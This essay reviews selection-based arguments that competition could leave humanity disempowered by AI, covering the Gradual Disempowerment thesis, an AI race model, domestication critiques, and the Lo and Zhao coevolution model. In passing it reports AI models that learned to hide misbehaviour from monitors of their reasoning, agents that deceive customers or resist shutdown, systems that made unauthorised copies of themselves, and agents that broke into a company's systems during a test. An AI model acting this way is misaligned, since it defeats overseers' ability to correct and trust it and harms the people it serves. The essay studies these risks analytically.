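The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a more general version of this argument. In a 2018 research agenda on the governance of AI, he argued that intense competition tempts decision-makers to sacrifice any human value that reduces performance, just as it tempts them to cut corners on safety. He had argued in 2015 that economic and military competition limits what societies can become in the long run, even though everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a time. In this argument, selection acts on the practices of firms and states, which spread when rivals imitate whoever is winning.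 The argument doesn't depend on AI, so we can test it against history, and the results are mixed. Competition has gone on for thousands of years, yet people in rich countries today have more rights and leisure than most of their ancestors had.

### Economies, cultures and states that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because these systems could not run without people. People steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them just by being necessary, which is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far. AI that could do most human work would weaken both kinds of influence.

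Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP in the United States, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. So people do most of the work and, by spending what they earn, decide most of what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others, but AI could take over the remaining tasks too. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would let it. Like Hendrycks, they point to AI's speed and to how easily firms can copy it. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and few comparable burdens apply to AI. Once people expect machines to take over an occupation, they stop training for it, which hastens the change.

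"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay prosperous, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

Their account of culture is explicitly evolutionary, in which ideas, customs and stories vary, people pass them on, and some spread further than others. Until now every idea has needed human hosts. This favoured useful ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, and limited the damage from harmful ones, because a community that adopted a ruinous belief tended to fail and the belief disappeared with it. If AI systems produce, recommend and consume much of the culture, an idea could spread because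 machines transmit it easily, and keep spreading after it had ruined the people who held it.

Their example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and companies trained later models on data that included this text. Models from other companies then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The behaviour did little damage, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it. Sydney shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass between AI systems through public writing, but also that developers can still suppress one they dislike.

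Finally, states have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need pushed governments towards public schooling and wider political rights. They point to *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens, and they expect a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to behave the same way. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and a population can revolt. Automated police and surveillance would weaken both checks. The oil states are only suggestive evidence, since Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters.

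One might hope that these systems would keep each other in check, as when a state regulates a market. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence can travel between them in harmful directions too. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI will have a motive to do the same. A remedy in one place can also make another place weaker:

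- If the state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, citizens no longer fund the state. They depend on it, and have lost one of their main holds over it.
- If the state regulates AI-made culture in order to protect people, it gains power over what voters see and believe.
- If voters get more direct power over the state, the state becomes more exposed to whatever AI has done to the culture.

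Selection is only part of this argument. It is clearest in the discussion of culture and in the claim that firms and states that keep people involved will lose to those that don't. The central mechanism is people's loss of leverage, which doesn't require competition. For example, a single world government that lived on AI revenue would have less reason to please its citizens.

The argument also needs only the claim that AI displaces people. Even if every AI system did what its operator asked, honestly and within the law, people could still lose control of the overall result. If that is right, displacement by well-behaved AI is dangerous in itself, and it matters less whether AI with fewer limits outcompetes AI with more. Hendrycks has since given a similar account in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper describes AI that starts by writing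 emails and ends up supervising departments and supply chains, while competitors outpace anyone who refuses to rely on it.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The argument assumes that AI will keep improving until it can replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that this progress will be uninterrupted. Kasirzadeh expects smaller harms from AI to accumulate until some event causes a collapse. The argument does depend on AI replacing people in almost every role, because a society that needed people for a fifth of its work would still have some reason to look after them. But it doesn't depend on uninterrupted progress. A ten-year pause would only delay the outcome, unless people used the time to change something.

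Dependence also differs from loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the aims, the rules and who is in charge. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. But many of those means depend on people being necessary. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers. Christiano made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they will eventually be unable to undo it, because nearly all the "people" doing anything will be AI systems that don't want them to. There may also be no single decision to undo. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control at the scale of humanity as a build-up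 of local delegations, many of them rational.

Workers notice when they lose their jobs, but *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people might lose their influence over culture without feeling any loss, because culture forms the preferences by which they judge it. This is possible but very hard to test, because a change that people have good reason to welcome would feel the same as one that has captured them. The argument would also cast doubt on every earlier change in values, including those that nearly everybody now approves of.

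Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, raised an objection to Critch's story that also applies here. He argued that loyal AI advisers would warn governments of an approaching catastrophe, and that the few states powerful enough to force a slowdown would have good reason to do so. Loyal advisers could also warn people that they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues accept that coordination between countries could help, but doubt it would last. They argue that every restriction on AI sacrifices some value, and the more it sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. If only some countries restrict AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. Yet Kulveit and colleagues also propose developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep pace with the competition. That could work only if AI can represent people loyally,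 so they have conceded part of the objection. How much they have conceded depends on whether people could tell a loyal delegate from a persuasive one.

People who own shares might also keep their influence without working. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, though, so the comparison is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

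*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, predicts that people will have to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. In that case, the first losers would be people who work without AI, and many others would gain influence for a time. The study also says that following an AI's advice disempowers someone only if it distorts their picture of reality or leads them to judgements or actions that aren't authentically theirs.

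### Races between players who look ahead

In most of these arguments the outcome arrives whether or not anybody foresees it. In a race game it arrives because the players foresee each other's moves. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known example. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. Each team's payoffs are:

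| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins and its AI is safe | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

*Enmity*, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each can see how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing a level below s − 0.2, and its expected payoff is then just under s − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). It will therefore undercut the leader whenever

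s − 0.2 > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > 0.2 / e.

So the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.2 / e and still win. When e is 1, the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. When e is 0.5, the chance is 60 per cent. When e is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so the chance is zero.

Enmity and the size of the lead drive this result. If the teams are level, any enmity pushes safety to zero. At e = 0.5, both teams would prefer that the leader take full precautions, since the leader would then expect 1 instead of 0.4 and the other team 0.5 instead of 0.2. They don't reach that outcome because the leader cannot trust the second team to hold back. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, which may be false where customers reward safety. Critch, who counts a race to the bottom on safety among his processes, notes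 that later policy research also found historical races to the top.

Nothing in this game reproduces, and there is no population of variants, so it is not a selection argument. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that risk rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble. Selection doesn't depend on such knowledge, and Barlow would outgrow Ashby even if neither manager had heard of the other. A race can also end quickly if the players trust each other or sign an agreement they can enforce, whereas one firm changing its mind hardly affects selection. The Anh Han and colleagues (2020) modelled a race in which developers imitate whichever competitors are doing well, so that safe and unsafe habits spread through a population, much as in Hendrycks's argument.

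### Those who welcome the outcome

Some people who predict this outcome don't mind it. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), argued in a 2023 talk that the succession from humanity to AI is inevitable, so people should prepare for it and not fear it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has long said that humans will not remain the crown of creation. He finds beauty in being a small part of a process that leads the universe towards greater complexity. He also expects advanced AI to be interested mainly in other AI and to move out into space, where most of the resources are.

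Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside discuss such views in their chapter on malicious use, because someone who holds them might deliberately release a dangerous AI. Hendrycks's forecast also gives a reason to reject Sutton's conclusion. Selection favours whatever spreads, so the successors would be the systems best at multiplying, and they need not be wise, kind or even conscious. Bostrom's empty Disneyland would count as a succession too. Hendrycks also rejects the claim that the outcome is inevitable, since he thinks coordination could prevent it. Schmidhuber's reassurance depends on AI leaving Earth soon. Until then, systems with no interest in people could still compete with them for land and energy, which is how absolute disempowerment begins.

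### The arguments compared

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents together. That description fits most of these arguments, but not the race game, in which teams choose the risk, or Christiano's influence-seekers, which plan ahead. In the table, an argument needs foresight if its outcome requires a human or AI to anticipate what others will do.

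| Argument | Unit selected | Needs misaligned AI? | Needs foresight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | AI agents | Yes, for the catastrophe | No |
| Bostrom (2004) | Minds that copy themselves | No | No |
| Christiano, on measures | Strategies that raise a score | Yes: AI pursues the measure and not what people want | No |
| Christiano, on influence | Behaviours that score well in training | Yes | Yes, by the AI |
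| Critch | Ways of producing and trading | Disputed: Critch thinks gradual slippage is enough | No |
| Dafoe | Practices of firms and states | No | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms, ideas and states, though lost leverage matters more | No | No |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | None: teams choose | No, only AI that may cause a disaster | Yes, by the teams |

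## If people choose which AI systems to keep, is it still natural selection?

Developers decide which version of an AI system to train further, managers decide which product to buy, and both can drop a system that misbehaves. Boudry and Friederich think this undoes most of Hendrycks's argument. In "The Selfish Machine?" (Philosophical Studies, 2025), they accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions and that natural selection has made much of the living world selfish. They deny that AI will therefore turn out selfish too, because animals, unlike AI systems, were shaped by selection that nobody directed.

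### How Darwinian is AI development?

A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still evolve very differently from wolves. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in what he calls a *Darwinian space*, where each dimension is one way a process can be more or less like textbook natural selection. One is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another is whether a small change in a trait makes only a small change in fitness, and a third is whether individuals succeed because of their own characteristics or by luck. Wolves are close to the textbook case on all of these. Slime moulds are further away, because they have no clear boundary between generations. So are most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't vary.

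Boudry and Friederich argue that AI evolves very differently from wolves, partly because its variation comes from a different source. When a cell copies its DNA, it makes roughly one mistake in every 100,000 letters, and repair lowers the rate to about one in ten billion or less. The remaining mistakes produce variation on which natural selection can act. Computers also copy files very accurately, but it is unclear whether copying errors would contribute anything to the evolution of AI, since designers can introduce whatever changes they like. Designers can also replace a whole system at once. Aircraft improved partly by trial and error, but also because engineers understood some physics and could make large changes they had good reason to expect would work.

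AI systems also inherit traits differently from animals. A wolf gets its traits from two parents, while an AI developer can borrow from any rival that publishes its methods or releases its models. Boudry and Friederich think this mixing of lineages partly reduces the force of natural selection. This seems to be the weakest of their points against Hendrycks. Bacteria also pass genes to unrelated neighbours, which helps antibiotic resistance spread faster. Borrowing between developers makes it harder to tell whose lineage is winning, but easier for a profitable habit to reach all of them, and Hendrycks's argument is about the habits.

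Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. People guide AI development by deciding which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the second decision matters more, because even if every change were random, the population would still move towards whatever the selectors wanted. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so a population can meet them fully while people determine its entire direction.

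### Domestication and the two senses of "natural selection"

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with pigeon fanciers and farmers to convince readers of the power of selection before he turned to nature. Boudry and Friederich also draw on breeding. They call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and say that it *goes feral* if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI decided to make GPT-5 and when to release it, whereas under natural selection GPT-4 would have competed with other models in the wild and produced GPT-5 as its offspring.

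Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions because dogs vary, pups take after their parents, and some dogs leave more pups than others. Yet breeders have mostly favoured obedient and gentle dogs, and owners often have to put down dogs that attack people, so the result is close to the opposite of selfishness. Fighting breeds are an exception because their breeders wanted aggression. Similarly, a domesticated AI need not be safe, since an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

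With this example Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". His reasoning, as they understand it, goes:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so AI undergoes natural selection.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.
3. So AI will tend to become selfish.

Step 1 is true if "natural selection" means any process that meets the conditions. Step 2 is plausible only if the term means *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. In the wider sense, dogs are a counterexample to step 2, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

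It would not help Hendrycks to reply that dogs are selfish in his technical sense because their friendliness spreads their genes. Boudry and Friederich point out that one can describe the genes of cocker spaniels as cunningly manipulating people into breeding more spaniels by giving the dogs floppy ears. The description isn't false, but it adds nothing to the observation that people like floppy ears, and it gives no reason to fear spaniels. An AI that spreads because its users like it is selfish in the same harmless way.

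### Does the argument need blind selection, or only selection for profit?

Boudry and Friederich report that Hendrycks, in an appendix to his paper, sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. His more practical answer, in the main text, is that he expects firms and governments to adopt the most effective agents available in order to beat their rivals. On this view, competition acts on AI partly through the choices managers make under it. Ashby's manager may have excellent foresight, but if the shop must match Barlow's prices or close, the manager will mostly use that foresight to find the cheapest agent.

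Suppose Barlow tries out two sales agents for a month and keeps the one that sells more. That agent sells more because it exaggerates how soon goods will arrive, but the manager looks only at the sales figures and never finds out. Barlow has deliberately kept the agent without choosing its exaggeration. Darwin used the term *unconscious selection* for cases like this, in which people keep the animals they value most and so change the breed without intending to. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* explains that Darwin thought unconscious selection had played a fundamental part in domestication, and that natural selection inevitably continued to operate in environments people had made. A market that selects on sales figures is more like unconscious selection than planned breeding.

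So whether the selectors have foresight matters less than Boudry and Friederich suggest, and what they reward and who suffers from the resulting traits matter more. If an agent steals from Barlow, the manager has every reason to replace it, and competition strengthens that reason. If it misleads customers without their noticing, the manager has a reason to keep it, and a manager who understood exactly what it was doing might be even keener. Boudry more or less grants this in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a later reply to critics. He says that tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, and that people may breed AI for similar purposes. He attributes the harm to people who want profit rather than to blind evolution, which seems right but doesn't reduce the harm.

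Selection for profit is therefore enough to support part of Hendrycks's conclusion. If misleading outsiders is profitable, firms will end up with AI that does it, however carefully they choose. Whether it is profitable is a separate question, and Boudry and Friederich's examples of aviation and nuclear power, which grew safer under competition, give some reason for optimism. But Hendrycks also expects AI to resist its own operators, which selection for profit explains much less well, because buyers have little reason to choose an agent that refuses to be switched off. For profit to favour such AI, buyers would have to become dependent on it before discovering the trait, or the trait would have to stay hidden.

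### Cowen's objections

The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar point soon after Hendrycks's paper came out in 2023. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. Users were already moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because they liked it better. A few might want a ruthless assistant, but Cowen pointed out that most of us don't try to hire ruthless employees. He thought the main question was how much ruthlessness buyers want in each line of work, and that Hendrycks had not addressed it.

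Cowen next objected that people can discipline AI with contracts. Economists study how a *principal*, such as a shop owner, can get good work out of an *agent* whose effort she can't observe. If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average income, she can charge it a fixed fee and let it keep whatever it earns. It then gains the full value of any extra effort, so it has no reason to slack. If the agent dislikes risk, she must protect it from some of the bad outcomes, so it will work less hard than is ideal, though often still quite hard. Cowen added that if AI systems did no work at all, people might stop investing in them, and those systems would die out.

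This reply works only if the AI wants what the contract offers and the owner can withhold it. Even then, the contract protects only the owner. An agent that keeps everything it earns from Barlow's customers has a strong incentive to overcharge them, so a contract that discourages an AI from turning on its operator can make matters worse for outsiders.

Cowen mainly objected that Hendrycks had published verbal arguments where biologists and economists would both have built a model. He found this especially odd because Hendrycks was publicly giving a probability of doom above 80 per cent. Cowen asked for a model that included contracts between people and AI, as well as AI that spreads by pleasing people.

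### A model in which people choose what to restore

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft from November of that year, supply a good part of what Cowen wanted. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who work on finance at MIT, imagine families of AI systems, or *lineages*, that share the same trained parameters and infrastructure. Each lineage consists of many equal-sized units of running AI, which they call instances. An *aligned* instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people. A *self-directed* instance spends everything on producing more instances. The share of a lineage's instances that behave in the aligned way, f, passes from one generation to the next, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In each cycle one of two things happens:

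- In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m successors. An aligned one leaves only m(1 − c), because the service costs it something.
- With probability p there is a shock, such as a fault in shared software, that hits every instance in the lineage at once. The lineage can restore h_A successors per instance by itself. People restore another h_H for each instance they decide to help.

People try to help the aligned instances. They help an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they never make a mistake, and if s is one half, they do no better than chance.

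Why would selection ever favour the aligned behaviour, which always costs something in normal cycles? The reason is that growth compounds. A lineage that doubles nine times and then loses everything has nothing left, and one that grows a little more slowly but survives the bad year will overtake it. Aligned instances act as insurance, since people are more likely to bring them back after a shock. Lo and Zhao show that the lineage which grows fastest in the long run has the following share of aligned instances, or 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1:

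f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are common and the service is cheap. The second is the incentive the lineage loses because people sometimes restore self-directed instances by mistake. The third is the incentive it loses because it can restore itself.

If people can't tell the difference at all, selection favours no alignment, however much good the aligned instances do. Their service may make humanity richer and better able to maintain AI, but the self-directed lineages benefit from that just as much, without paying for it. For the same reason accuracy has to exceed a threshold before selection favours any alignment:

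s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

Suppose shocks come in 2 per cent of cycles, the service costs a tenth of an instance's resources, and a lineage can't restore itself. The threshold is then about 86 per cent. The aligned share that selection favours depends on accuracy as follows:

| How often people judge correctly | Aligned share of the fastest-growing lineage |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
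| 95% | about 15% |
| 90% | about 8% |
| 85% | 0% |

If a lineage can restore a tenth as many instances as people can, the threshold rises to about 93 per cent. Once it can restore about a fifth as many, even perfect judgement isn't enough.

Below the threshold, wholly self-directed lineages grow fastest. People may still repair AI systems, and the systems may still need those repairs, but selection does not favour usefulness. Lo and Zhao then model the effect on people. They assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow faster, that self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly or shrink, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the aligned share is too low and AI can outgrow humanity without any human help, the human population falls to zero. Some alignment may not be enough to prevent this. For example, suppose a lineage can restore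 a twentieth as much as people can and humanity needs a tenth of instances to be aligned. Selection favours some alignment if people judge correctly 89 per cent of the time, but they must judge correctly about 96 per cent of the time for the aligned share to reach a tenth.

The result is different when AI can't recover from shocks by itself. As the number of people falls, they do less repair work, so shocks shrink the AI population. The AI then does less harm, and people never die out. Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. In this model, that dependence protects people from extinction but doesn't make the machines kind.

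The accuracy of human judgement can also change. Checking which systems deserve help takes time and money, but people who never check benefit from better AI too. Lo and Zhao show that if the benefits are shared equally, the people who check lose out to those who don't, and careful judgement dies out. Growth in AI has a similar effect when people's total capacity for repairs is limited, because each instance can then expect less help from people and gains less by earning it.

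The decline of humanity in the model follows fairly directly from the assumption that self-directed AI harms people and does more harm as it spreads. The model shows how selection could produce self-directed AI, but not that such AI would shrink the population. In the version that yields the threshold, people give AI nothing in normal times. Elsewhere, Lo and Zhao let people give a reward, worth a fraction B of the ordinary yield, to the instances they judge to be aligned. Selection then favours complete alignment whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. If the service uses a tenth of an instance's resources (c = 0.1) and the reward is worth half the ordinary yield (B = 0.5), people need to judge correctly only 60 per cent of the time (s = 0.6). Since customers already pay for AI that serves them, this version seems closer to the present world, and it is much nearer to Cowen's view than to Hendrycks's.

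The selection can also be very slow. With the numbers in the table and 95 per cent accuracy, the best mixed lineage grows only about 1.1 per cent faster per cycle than a wholly self-directed one, so it takes about 200 cycles on average to gain a tenfold lead. Lo and Zhao assume a cycle lasts between three months and a year, so gaining that lead would take 50 to 200 years. Developers could change their methods many times in that period.

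### Traits that the selectors would reject

The model depends on how well people can tell aligned systems from self-directed ones, and a sufficiently capable AI might make this harder by behaving well while they are watching. Hendrycks raises this possibility in his appendix. Boudry and Friederich agree that such an AI would subvert its own domestication, but they consider this a nearly circular defence of his argument. An AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection must have been selfish before the selection that was supposed to make it so. A Darwinian explanation would need agents to become gradually more selfish over many generations without the designers ever noticing and correcting it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

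There are at least two ways out of the circle. Faulty training might produce the first selfish agents, as Christiano feared, and selection would then only have to preserve them. Or selection might produce concealment directly. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. They need not have had a secret plan, because the penalty applied only to what the testers could see and so put no pressure on the rest. In Lo and Zhao's model, too, penalties favour real compliance only if they are strong enough to make self-direction unprofitable but not so strong that evading them becomes the better option.

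But a hidden trait can survive selection without spreading. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 agents, of which 20 would steal from it. Fifteen steal during the test and are discarded, while the other five wait. The remaining thieves are all good concealers, but they still make up only about half a per cent of the agents, as they did before the test. To become the majority, they would need an advantage over honest agents in something buyers reward. If they left 20 per cent more successors in each cycle, they would outnumber the honest agents after about 29 cycles, but with a 1 per cent advantage it would take about 530. So concealment explains how a dangerous minority could survive, but to explain why it would grow, Hendrycks still needs cheating to give agents a competitive advantage.

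A minority might still be enough to cause a disaster. Boudry and Friederich reply that if deceptive AI destroyed us without selfishness having built up gradually, natural selection would not be the cause, though they admit this would be little consolation.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, goes further and doubts that current AI systems deceive anybody in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions, but if the trick works, more copies of its genes survive. A deployed chatbot gets no comparable benefit. It produces deceptive text because it learned from people, who deceive each other, much as it will declare its love in the right kind of story. *Instrumental succession* (2026) similarly concludes that imitation of human self-preservation explains the reported cases better than any drive of the AI's own. That may well be true of today's systems. But developers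 decide what to keep partly by how a system behaves, so deception that happens to please users or pass tests can help a system get kept, which is the feedback Boudry says is missing. The sales agent at Barlow, which has no information about its own survival, is an example.

### Evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up these questions in a 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) on *evolvable AI*, meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry and Friederich's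 distinction between domesticated and feral AI is nearly the same. The "major transition" in the title is a change on the scale of the first cells or the first many-celled organisms, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight of them in almost four billion years.

An example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of parasites, without anyone intending it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current methods are moving in that direction. They mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the successful versions go into an archive that supplies the next parents. Boudry objects that an agent's success there depends mainly on its scores in programming tests that people chose, so the system is still a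 breeding programme. He seems right about this system, but if agents also wrote the tests, it would be much harder to tell whether people were still doing the breeding.

The two sides also draw opposite lessons from the fact that AI can be improved by design. Boudry and Friederich argue that designed improvements make AI less Darwinian and therefore less worrying. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind the PNAS paper, stresses that evolvable AI could inherit traits its predecessors had acquired and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Steels calls its potential speed "deeply alarming". A companion paper to Lo and Zhao's model, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), uses "Darwinian" only for selection among existing variants, "Lamarckian" where successors inherit learned improvements, and "agent-directed" where the agents themselves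 decide how to spend their search effort. How far a process departs from Darwin's model gives some indication of how fast it could go, but little indication of whether the result would be good for people.

The PNAS paper argues against the comparison with farm animals because farmers select for traits like milk yield or cob size, which don't affect their control over the animal or plant. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters and are no harder to control. But a chess program only plays chess. An agent that handles a firm's money and correspondence has more opportunities to escape control, and its skill at the job would help it use them.

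The PNAS paper also objects that domestication assumes central control. When developers publish a model's parameters, anybody can copy and alter it. A firm might select for docility, but platforms that adopt the model might then select for holding people's attention, and criminals for getting past filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without central direction, often unconsciously, and that many selectors with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. This is a fair point about convergence, but it also weakens his reassurance, because without central control the population can evolve in ways none of its breeders intended, even if somebody controls each copy.

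He agrees that AI that went feral would be hard to get rid of. Every imperfect attempt would leave the most resistant systems to multiply, just as incomplete antibiotic treatment leaves resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest between attackers and defenders, like the one over computer viruses, in which well-behaved AI helps to hunt down feral systems. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, although human hunters did wipe out several large animal species. He thinks feral AI would threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond.

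Boudry's response appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in May 2026, and PNAS later published a shorter version as a letter, along with *Reply to Boudry*. In that reply, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even if people remain in control, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and will miss rare catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Boudry points out that farmers always bred animals by their outward traits, knowing nothing about genes. But his paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that unexpectedly proved poisonous, which is the kind of accident his critics have in mind.

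Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should plan for the worst one. Boudry finds this one-sided because it ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology. For example, countries that avoided nuclear power burned more fossil fuel, and more people died from the pollution. Still, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less in practice than the tone of their exchange suggests.

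Boudry and Friederich say AI systems would go feral as soon as they started copying themselves without human supervision. They fear that blind selection would then take over if the copies also varied and competed for resources such as money and computing time. Boudry adds that a drive for self-preservation would need thousands of generations or more of blind selection to develop. On their view, even AI beyond human control might not evolve blindly, because it could plan its own improvement. However, selection could still act among several such systems even if each planned its own improvement.

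Müller and colleagues set similar conditions, since they think AI that can replicate with heritable variation opens the way to uncontrolled evolution. But they don't say how many generations would have to pass before it became dangerous. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, and others where systems exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible. The evidence covers copying better than variation. A system that made exact copies of itself without supervision would be feral by Boudry and Friederich's test, but, like most computer viruses, it would not evolve.

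Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurements. They want an assessment of whether the whole system around a model can evolve, separate from any assessment of how capable or deceptive the model is. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI that shows how the two assessments can differ. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were capable and badly out of control, but Lo and Zhao don't mention any that copied themselves without supervision, so their account gives no reason to call the agents feral by Boudry and Friederich's test.

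## How quickly do markets replace less efficient firms?

If profit decides which AI systems people keep, the pressure on Ashby's manager to give up human approval depends on how quickly a slightly less profitable shop loses business. Hendrycks writes that companies which resist handing decisions to AI will "simply be outcompeted", but he doesn't say how long this would take. Economists have argued since 1950 about how well markets remove inefficient firms. Most of them wanted to know whether they could keep assuming that firms maximise profit when managers rarely do the textbook calculations, but their answers also apply to Ashby.

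### Alchian's travellers and Friedman's firms

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon everyone still moving is on that road. If the petrol stations moved to another road, other travellers could keep going, and the traffic pattern would change although nobody had changed route.

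He made the same point about wages. Suppose wages rise, and every manager truthfully says he has no plans to change his staffing. Firms that already employ fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. If the machines are AI agents, this is a version of the displacement claim in which no firm replaces any of its workers.

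Alchian argued that surviving firms only have to be better than their actual rivals, and that some are lucky. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, until the player who won the first toss loses the lead. Alchian reports that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand if the players left the game to their heirs. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have survived by chance.

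Milton Friedman (1953) drew a much stronger conclusion from the same idea. He argued that a firm might act out of habit or at random, but if its behaviour happens to match what a well-informed profit-maximiser would do, it will prosper and expand. Otherwise it will lose resources and survive only with money from outside. He concluded that economists can treat firms *as if* they maximised profit. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal issue on evolutionary theories of business, points out that Alchian expected relatively better firms to survive, whereas Friedman expected the best possible ones to survive.

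Hendrycks needs something closer to Friedman's version, because Alchian's lets Ashby keep its approver.

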